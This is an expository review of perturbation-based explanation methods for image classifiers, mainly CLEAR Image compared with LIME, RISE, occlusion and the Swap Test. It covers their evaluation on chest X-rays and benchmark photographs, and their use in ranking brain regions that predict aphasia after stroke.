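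The results were similar for both networks. On the artificial images, the example maps from CLEAR Image and LIME focus tightly on the relevant shapes, while those from Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations spread over a wider area. On the X-rays, White and colleagues concede that, judging by the IoU scores, the segmentation could be better.

The samples are small but probably large enough to rule out chance. If the scores varied between X-rays with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 95 of them would have a margin of error of about 0.06. The narrow range of cases is a bigger problem, since all 95 X-rays show one disease and come from one collection, which the team had cleaned by hand.

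The running times of 20 seconds per artificial image and 38 seconds per X-ray do not include training the generator. They are acceptable for studying individual patients but slow for checking thousands of images.

White and colleagues also tested which parts of their method matter. On the X-rays, they combined two ways of splitting the image with two fillings:

- their own split, filled from the contrast image
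- Felzenszwalb's algorithm, filled from the contrast image
- their own split, filled with black
- Felzenszwalb's algorithm, filled with black

The paper calls the combination of its own split and the contrast image the "Best Configuration". The comparison of four versions is useful evidence for both choices, because everything else stayed the same. But all four used logistic regression, so the experiment does not show whether the logistic equation is better than a linear one. The comparison with LIME can't show this either, because LIME also differs from CLEAR Image in its split, filling and sampling.

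### Why the doctor's marks favour CLEAR Image

The contrast image gives CLEAR Image information about the disease that the methods it is compared with don't have. Its generator learned from about two thousand X-rays how a chest with fluid differs from a healthy one, and the regions come partly from the places where the generator changed the image. A map that showed only those changes could score well against the doctor's marks without using the classifier.

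The lung mask adds to this advantage by keeping CLEAR Image's high scores inside the lungs, while Grad-CAM and LIME can highlight any part of the X-ray. For example, if the lungs cover 20 of the 49 squares and the fluid lies in one of those 20, a random ranking that puts the lung squares first scores 0.18 on average, about twice the average for a random ranking of all 49.

White and colleagues point out that methods without a contrast image sometimes highlight parts known to be irrelevant to the disease. The classifier may have used those parts anyway, in which case the competing method's map would be correct but would still lose the pointing game.

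Scrambling the classifier's weights and running CLEAR Image again could separate the two explanations for its lead. If CLEAR Image still kept much of its lead in pointing score, the lead would come from the generator. White and colleagues did not report such a control. Klotz and colleagues ran a similar test in their study of satellite images, measuring how an explanation changes when the model's weights are randomized.

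LIME is the only black-box method in the comparison. White and colleagues discuss occlusion and Kernel SHAP as related methods but did not test them or RISE. They ran LIME with quickshift, which did poorly in the malaria study until the researchers tuned it. White and colleagues adjusted the kernel size for each dataset, but LIME with SLIC regions might have come closer.

The team that designed CLEAR Image also designed the pointing game it won. Their reason for a new game is sound, because the older version doesn't fit images with several targets or maps made of flat regions. CLEAR Image also came out ahead on IoU, a standard measure, which makes it less likely that the result depended on the new game. But both measures use the same doctor's marks, so neither accounts for the advantage from the generator and the mask.

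White and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a user study. They say such studies are slow and expensive, need careful design by experts in the field, and should come after objective measures like theirs. That order is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a radiologist would make better decisions with these explanations. They also argue that because explanations are not always trustworthy, a method should measure its own fidelity so that it can warn the user. This is an advantage, since none of the three competing methods provides a comparable figure, but a low fidelity error does not show that the regions are the ones a doctor would mark.

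### Deletion and insertion

Tests on the classifier itself avoid the problem with human annotations. Petsiuk and colleagues evaluated RISE with two such tests, deletion and insertion, which the document experiments also used. According to Gu and colleagues, these tests became central to the evaluation of black-box explanations. Deletion removes regions from the most important to the least, and insertion restores them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a low average probability in deletion and a high one in insertion.

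The three-region classifier from the previous section illustrates what each test can detect. Regions A and B are each sufficient and C is irrelevant. When regions are deleted in the correct order A, B, C and filled in from the contrast image, the classifier's successive outputs are 1, 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.0067, which average 0.50. The table compares three orders.

| Order, most important first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
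|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A, C, B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C, A, B | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Insertion gives A, B, C and A, C, B almost the same score, because the probability is already 0.99 after A and the next region makes no visible difference. Deletion scores A, C, B worse than A, B, C, but gives A, C, B and C, A, B the same score. If the classifier needed both A and B, a mistake in second place would worsen the insertion score but not the deletion score.

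The deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the regions. Occlusion, LIME and CLEAR Image can all rank A and B above C in this example, so they would get the same scores. Those scores would not reflect CLEAR Image's finding that A and B are each sufficient, or the error of 0.25 in every row of LIME's equation.

Deletion is also a less reliable test when an image contains redundant evidence. In one satellite image, Klotz and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance and tracked the probability of "agricultural land". It was 0.98 after they had removed 10 per cent of the pixels, 0.64 after 50 per cent and 0.31 after 90 per cent. Farmland filled much of the scene, so any remaining field was enough for the classifier. Even a correct explanation of such an image gets a poor deletion score. An X-ray with more evidence than the classifier needs has the same problem on a smaller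 scale.

### When the test and the method share a filling

Deletion and insertion must fill the removed regions with something, and the choice of filling can decide which method scores better. Suppose a black patch over A or B has the same effect on the three-region classifier as clear lung, but a black patch over the shoulder, region C, creates an edge that lowers the logit by 18. Occlusion with black squares then ranks C first, with a score of 0.95 compared with 0.007 each for A and B. Swapping in regions from the contrast image correctly shows that the shoulder's content does not matter. The table gives the results for both rankings with each filling.

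| Test and filling | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion with contrast image (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Deletion with black | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Insertion with contrast image (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Insertion with black | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Each ranking scores best when the test fills regions the same way the ranking method did. If regions are filled with black, both tests would confirm that the shoulder is the most important region. The classifier does respond strongly to a black shoulder, but this result gives no information about the fluid. A deletion test with a contrast image would likewise favour CLEAR Image, and any fault in the contrast image would affect the explanation and its test in the same way.

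This example shows how the bias can arise, not how large it is in practice. Klotz and colleagues argue that this problem affects every test based on removal. It also affected the test that Jain and colleagues ran. Klotz and colleagues also measured how reliable one such test is. A reliable test should give similar scores after a small disturbance of the image or the network, and different scores after a disturbance that changes the predicted class. On satellite images with ten colour bands, the test's reliability was 0.64 when removed segments were filled with the average colour and 0.61 when they were filled with black, where 1 is perfect. Removing the least important segments first and filling them with the average colour raised it to 0.75. In this experiment, the order of removal mattered more than the choice between average colour and black.

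Anani and colleagues found another way in which deletion can mislead. They tested explanations from two gradient-based methods, computed at a network's last layer. These explanations located the evidence no better than chance, yet removing their top-ranked pixels sharply reduced the network's confidence. The maps had a grid-like pattern, and removing a grid of pixels probably disrupts the prediction wherever the object is.

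In the same study, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) caused the steepest early fall when the explanations covered the input pixels. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network. The deletion test set pixels to zero, as RISE's masks do to hidden pixels, which may have helped RISE. But LRP does not replace any pixels and did about as well, so this similarity can't be the only reason for good results.

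Some newer methods use a greedy search that tries at each step to raise the same outputs that the insertion test averages, so a good insertion score is weaker evidence for them than for methods that never ran the test. Better insertion scores also don't always come with better deletion scores. On one version of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, starting the greedy search from TRACE's best set raised the insertion score from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsened the deletion score from 0.046 to 0.072.

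### Benchmarks of occlusion, LIME and RISE

Nishankar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the three older methods, using 1,000 photographs and eight networks. The networks were one convolutional network (ResNet-50), one standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and six newer designs, including Swin-B, which restricts attention to small windows, and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. They tested all the methods on the same images and scored them with the same software.

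The evaluation uses the standard pointing game, in which the highest-scoring pixel must fall inside a box around the object. It measures stability as the largest change in the explanation when small disturbances are added to the image. It estimates faithfulness as the correlation between the scores of groups of pixels and the drop in the classifier's output when those pixels are removed.

| | Occlusion | LIME | RISE |
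|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Pointing game, ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Pointing game, Swin-B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Pointing game, smaller EfficientViT | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Pointing game, average of eight networks | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Largest change after a small disturbance, average (lower is better) | 1.00 | 1.78 | 0.29 |
| Faithfulness estimate, average (higher is better) | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.11 |
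| Seconds per explanation | 11.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

LIME does best of the three methods at pointing to the object, which tests agreement with a person's box, and worst on the faithfulness estimate, which tests agreement with the classifier. RISE does the opposite. The evidence on faithfulness is weak, though, because the differences between the methods fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A second faithfulness measure did not distinguish the methods. All its values lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while the scores for single images varied by about 0.23.

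In the pointing game, a random point falls inside the boxes 61 per cent of the time because they are large and usually central, so RISE's 0.68 on Swin-B is only slightly better than chance. Nishankar and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share of the total score that falls within the object's exact outline, but did not apply it to occlusion, LIME or RISE. Several gradient-based explanations that scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on this measure.

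The scoring software took the absolute value of every score before the comparison, so a region that counts strongly against the class looked as important as one that counts strongly for it. This may have hurt LIME and occlusion, which give signed scores, and would also affect CLEAR Image.

The average rank correlation between the pointing results of pairs of networks was only 0.35, where 1 means the same ranking of the methods and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT, it was 0.17. The networks differ in size as well as design, so design may not be the only cause of these low correlations. White and colleagues tested CLEAR Image on DenseNet and VGG, which are both convolutional, so its lead over Grad-CAM and LIME may not hold for a hospital system built on a vision transformer.

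Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods, including occlusion and RISE but not LIME, on four convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. They used 100 photographs that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. In one test, which needed no human annotations, they arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, explained one class and measured what share of the reliably top-ranked pixels lay in the photograph of that class. A random explanation would score 25 per cent. When the top 10 per cent of pixels were treated as top-ranked, RISE and occlusion were nearly perfect on ResNet-18.

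Occlusion was less robust than RISE when the explanation covered the input pixels, which Anani and colleagues attribute to RISE's random masks. On ViT-B/16, RISE had the best balance of robustness and localisation, while the other methods did poorly on at least one of the two. Anani and colleagues recommend RISE and LRP overall.

Nishankar and colleagues conclude instead that perturbation methods need far more computation than gradient-based ones and bring little benefit. Their default for transformers is Grad-CAM, which takes 0.03 seconds, but they make an exception for networks like EfficientViT, where it often points away from the object. On ViT-B/16, RISE had the lowest pointing score of the three perturbation methods.

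The results differ largely because the studies use different measures. A pointing game depends on one pixel, and RISE's maps are smooth and diffuse, so their highest pixel can easily fall off the object even if most of the high scores are on it. The grid test counts thousands of pixels, so one misplaced pixel matters less. In both studies, RISE is the most stable of the methods they share.

Stability is not accuracy, however. In the satellite study, Klotz and colleagues included a random map as a control, and on two of three datasets it was more stable on average than every real method. That study used only ResNets and compared occlusion with LIME but not RISE. Averaged over the three datasets, its results were:

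| | Occlusion | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Removal of whole segments | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Share of top pixels on the right land type | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Occlusion leads LIME on one measure and is nearly level on the other two. LIME lacks the localisation advantage it had on photographs, probably because a single land type can fill most of a satellite image, so almost any map hits it. The two localisation measures also scored lowest of the ten in the reliability check, at 0.51 and 0.52, which supports this explanation.

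None of these three teams tested CLEAR Image, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the leads of 31 and 27 per cent. White and colleagues published their code and the generator for the artificial images, and the X-ray collection is public, so an outside team could repeat the original experiment. The most informative additions to it would be RISE, a vision transformer, a second doctor's marks and a run with scrambled weights.

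## Ranking brain regions in stroke patients

Brain scans suit CLEAR Image because researchers routinely fit each scan to a standard template brain, so a given position shows roughly the same structure in everyone. A single atlas of the template can supply the regions for every scan, and a real scan from a person in the other class can replace the GAN-generated contrast image needed for the chest X-rays.

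### The Swap Test for Alzheimer's disease

Swapping regions between real brain scans predates CLEAR Image. Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020) introduced the Swap Test in *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, for networks that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. They rejected blank patches because these resemble the tissue loss that Alzheimer's causes, so covering any part of a healthy brain can push the network towards "Alzheimer's".

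The Swap Test works as follows:

1. Pick a reference scan at random from the opposite class, among those that the network classifies correctly.
2. Copy a cube of the person's scan, 20 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide, to the same position in the reference scan, and record the probability of Alzheimer's.
3. Do this for every cube.
4. Repeat with other reference scans, five in all, and average the results.

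CLEAR Image puts contrast regions into the patient's image and infers from its regression equation whether a region is sufficient. The Swap Test does the reverse, putting one cube of the patient's image into the contrast image, so it measures sufficiency directly. It should therefore find two cubes that are each sufficient on their own, but it would miss two that matter only together.

Nigri and colleagues compared the Swap Test with occlusion on four networks, using 50 scans. They first disturbed each scan slightly and measured how much the map changed. The Swap Test's maps changed by 15.5 to 17.4 and occlusion's by 24.9 to 41.9, while the maps of different people differed by 30.6 on average. So in three of the four networks, a small disturbance changed an occlusion map about as much as, or more than, switching to another person would. Some of the Swap Test's advantage probably comes from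 averaging over five references, which smooths its maps.

The second test ran each method in reverse, replacing everything except the cube. The reversed map should correlate negatively with the original. The correlations were −0.36 to −0.64 for the Swap Test and −0.06 to 0.22 for occlusion. This comparison is less fair to occlusion, because reversing it blanks nearly the whole brain. In one patient, the Swap Test marked the hippocampus, a memory structure that Alzheimer's damages, while occlusion marked an area outside the brain.

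*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024), a review of 75 studies, describes the Swap Test as a way to keep the altered scan realistic. It also mentions a study that used occlusion but covered atlas regions instead of square tiles. Atlas regions have anatomical meaning, but filling them with blanks still makes the scan unrealistic.

### From 758 patients to one ranking

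The stroke study by White and colleagues (journal version 2024) combined atlas regions with real contrast scans. It covered 758 English-speaking stroke survivors who described a picture aloud as part of a standard test for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The researchers counted the roughly 34 per cent who scored below 60 as aphasic. The network predicted from a brain scan whether a patient had scored 60 or more. The scans were taken almost four years after the stroke on average, whereas a hospital would want a forecast from a scan taken in the first days.

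A network that reads three-dimensional scans can have millions of parameters, which is a lot to fit with data from a few hundred patients. The researchers therefore laid 64 horizontal slices of each brain side by side in one flat image, always in the same order, and shrank it to 256 by 256 pixels. In an 8 by 8 grid, each slice gets only about 32 by 32 pixels. They then trained a ResNet-18, a small standard network pretrained on photographs, on these images.

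The atlas divides the grey matter into 116 regions. Most regions extend through several slices, so each appears as several separate patches in the stitched image. For a scan with a high recovery probability, such as 0.96, CLEAR Image takes replacement regions from a scan with a low probability. It then fits the logistic regression to a sample of more than 1,000 perturbed images instead of every combination of replacements. White and colleagues did this for 100 predictions and averaged each region's coefficients.

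The twelve highest-ranked regions were all in the left hemisphere, which handles language in most people. The first three were:

- The superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the side of the brain that processes the sounds of speech. Its rear part belongs to Wernicke's area, traditionally associated with understanding language.
- The middle temporal gyrus, the ridge below it, which helps to connect words with their meanings.
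- The triangular part of the inferior frontal gyrus, which forms part of Broca's area. Researchers long considered this area essential for producing speech.

The role of Broca's area is now disputed. *Beyond Broca's and Wernicke's* describes a theory that one part of the area handles grammar and another supports general abilities such as working memory. *Mapping spoken language and cognitive deficits in post-stroke aphasia* links it to problem solving, based on a small sample.

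The other nine regions were, in order, the postcentral gyrus, the supramarginal gyrus, the opercular part of the inferior frontal gyrus, the insula, the caudate, the temporal pole, the inferior parietal region, the middle frontal gyrus and the hippocampus. The list is plausible, which makes it less likely that the network relied on something unrelated to language. But a simple map of where aphasic patients have damage would probably also highlight the left hemisphere, so the list's plausibility is weak evidence that the order is right.

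### What an average over patients measures

In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) consider global explanations very hard to obtain. Averaging 100 local explanations is a practical shortcut. It also reduces the noise from random sampling, to about a tenth of the noise in one explanation if the errors are independent.

Averaging a region's coefficients across patients combines how strongly the region affects the output with how often it does. Suppose region A has a coefficient of 8 in 10 patients and 0 in the other 90, while region B has a coefficient of 2 in 60 patients and 0 in the other 40. Their averages are 0.8 and 1.2, so B ranks higher even though A's nonzero coefficients are four times as large. This ranking may suit someone choosing inputs for a new network, since B helps with more patients, but it would mislead a doctor treating one of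 the 10 patients for whom A affects the output.

Each patient has a separate equation, so patients with large coefficients also count for more in the average. Averaging the ranks, or counting how often each region comes in the top five, would avoid this.

### What the ranking bought

White and colleagues used the ranking to make new images that showed only the top regions, at the scan's original resolution. In tests within the training data, eight regions worked best, or seven when the images also included three clinical variables: the initial severity of the aphasia, the size of the damage in the left hemisphere, and the time since the stroke. The software drew these variables into the image as symbols, such as a pentagon that grows with the size of the damage.

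The researchers divided the patients into five groups and held one back for the final test. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy on that group, which is the average of its accuracy on patients with aphasia and its accuracy on the others, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives p-values for the comparison of each model with the best one, corrected for multiple comparisons. Values below 0.05 count as significant.

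| Input | Balanced accuracy | Margin, journal version | Margin, 2023 preprint | p-value against the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stitched images | 0.807 | ± 0.03 | ± 0.004 | 0.043 |
| Selected regions | 0.811 | ± 0.05 | ± 0.004 | 0.079 |
| Clinical variables only | 0.813 | none given | none given | 0.044 |
| Whole images and clinical variables | 0.829 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.004 | 0.103 |
| Selected regions and clinical variables | 0.854 | ± 0.01 | ± 0.002 | |

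The model in the third row is a plain logistic regression that predicts patients' outcomes and is separate from the logistic surrogate inside CLEAR Image. For the significance test, the researchers refitted it four times on three quarters of the training data, which gave 0.810 ± 0.034.

The first two rows give the most direct test of the selection, and the selected regions' balanced accuracy was 0.004 higher. If the five groups were equal in size, the test group had about 150 patients, about 50 of them aphasic. Classifying one more aphasic patient correctly raises the balanced accuracy by about 0.01, so the difference is equivalent to less than one patient. With the clinical variables added, the difference grew to 0.025, or two to three aphasic patients, but it was not significant.

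The best model beat the plain logistic regression significantly, by about 0.04. This is evidence that the scans add something to the clinical variables, but not that the choice of regions adds anything. White and colleagues say they have not established that deep learning substantially outperforms traditional methods.

The preprint's margins of error in the table are between 5 and 12.5 times smaller than those in the journal version. For the journal version, the researchers compared the four networks they had trained on overlapping parts of the data. They simulated 800 comparisons between equally good models and found that the usual tests reported a difference far too often, so they corrected for the overlap. Even the wider margins leave out the uncertainty from which patients end up in the test group, because all four networks were tested on the same patients. With about 150 patients, that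 uncertainty is roughly ± 0.06 for a single model. It matters less for differences between models, since they are tested on the same group.

In the preprint, White and colleagues also tested something close to a control, using images of three white-matter tracts (bundles of nerve fibres), which CLEAR Image had not ranked. These scored 0.803 alone and 0.834 with the clinical variables, which is 0.008 and 0.020 lower than CLEAR Image's regions. A better control would use random sets of left-hemisphere regions, or the regions that strokes damage most often, at the same resolution. Sharper images may explain part of the gain over whole images, which lost detail when the software shrank them.

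The exact order probably mattered little for accuracy. The top three regions alone scored above 0.79.

### Correlated damage and independent swaps

Because strokes follow the blood vessels, they tend to damage neighbouring regions together. White and colleagues point out that the network can therefore extract the same information in different ways, and that it is hard to say indisputably which features matter.

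This concerns what the network learned, not the table of perturbed images. When making those images, the software can replace the superior temporal gyrus and leave the middle temporal gyrus alone, even if strokes rarely damage one without the other. The regression can then separate the two regions' effects, which a regression on patient records often can't do.

Suppose 40 of 100 patients have damage in both regions A and B, 56 in neither, 2 only in A and 2 only in B. A network that uses only A and one that uses only B will give different predictions for only 4 patients. CLEAR Image would rank A first for one network and B first for the other, and each ranking would be correct for its network. A ranking from one trained network therefore shows which regions that network uses, but an equally accurate network might use different ones. Repeating the ranking for several networks trained from different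 random starts would show how stable it is.

Independent swaps also have a cost, since they produce combinations of damaged and intact tissue that the network rarely or never saw in training.

The ranking is weak evidence about what causes aphasia. The two parts of Broca's area ranked third and sixth, but a later analysis found that damage there did not help predict long-term speech problems. In *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) studied 134 patients with left frontal lobe damage, drawn from the same database and tested with the same picture description. They found that long-term speech problems were instead predicted by damage to nearby white matter, around the front part of a tract called the arcuate fasciculus. Patients with damage mainly to the tract also spoke worse than those with damage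 mainly to Broca's area.

Both results can be true, because the network may treat damage in Broca's area as a sign of damage to the fibres next to it. The tract could not have appeared in the ranking, because the atlas has only grey-matter regions. White and colleagues warn in the preprint against inferring that grey matter matters most for recovery, since strokes damage grey and white matter together and the grey-matter regions include some white matter. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues excluded patients whose damage reached the rear speech areas, so their results don't apply to the two temporal regions at the top of the ranking.

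### The choice of contrast scan

A generated contrast image ideally differs from the original only in the signs of disease. Another person's scan also differs in age, anatomy and sometimes scanner, so swapping in a region from it changes all of these at once.

The location of the stroke in the contrast scan matters most. When the network predicts recovery, the replacement tissue comes from someone with a low predicted probability of recovery. If that person's stroke missed the supramarginal gyrus, the swap replaces intact tissue with intact tissue, and the region scores about zero. With another contrast scan, the same region might rank first. Averaging over 100 patients does not solve this if the same few contrast scans are reused, because the same strokes then affect every explanation. Using five contrast scans per patient, as in the Swap Test, would take about 5,000 classifier runs, or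 under two minutes at the speed estimated for the X-rays.

Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *3D ReX*, show how much the filling can matter. They trained a network on scans of 655 stroke patients and 581 healthy people, and it classified 97 per cent of the test scans correctly. They then looked for the tissue responsible for its decisions, using three fillings:

- With zeros, the explanations lay close to the patient's stroke damage.
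- With patches from a healthy person's scan, they pointed to a different part of the brain.
- With the average brightness, they found nothing interpretable.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the network may use more than the damaged area, and call for larger tests. Another possible explanation is that the patients' scans and the healthy scans came from different collections. The network may have learned to recognise the collection, and a patch from a healthy scan would carry signs of where it came from. This is less of a problem in the stroke study because all its scans come from one database, though from three scanner models.

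The seams around swapped regions are also a problem. Alignment matches the overall shape of two brains, but their folds still differ, so a ridge can break off at the edge of a swapped region. If the contrast patient's damage covers three regions and the software swaps only one, the pasted damage ends abruptly at an atlas border. Averaging over several contrast scans reduces effects specific to one pair of scans, but not effects that all seams share.

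One way to measure that effect is to swap a region between two patients in the same class who both have it intact. Any change in the classifier's probability must come from the seam or from ordinary differences between people. White and colleagues call for more work on how faithful such explanations are for MRI scans.

*RegionFM* (Zhang and Tang, 2026) avoids swapping by building the regions into a classifier that detects cognitive impairment. The classifier makes a separate volume for each brain region, converts each volume into numbers with a pretrained network, and adds up the regions' contributions to the logit. It was nearly as accurate as a network trained on whole scans. Computing the contributions requires no surrogate or contrast scan, but the approach can't explain an existing black-box classifier. Correlated damage is also a more direct problem, because the classifier learns the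 contributions from real patients, whose regions do not vary independently.
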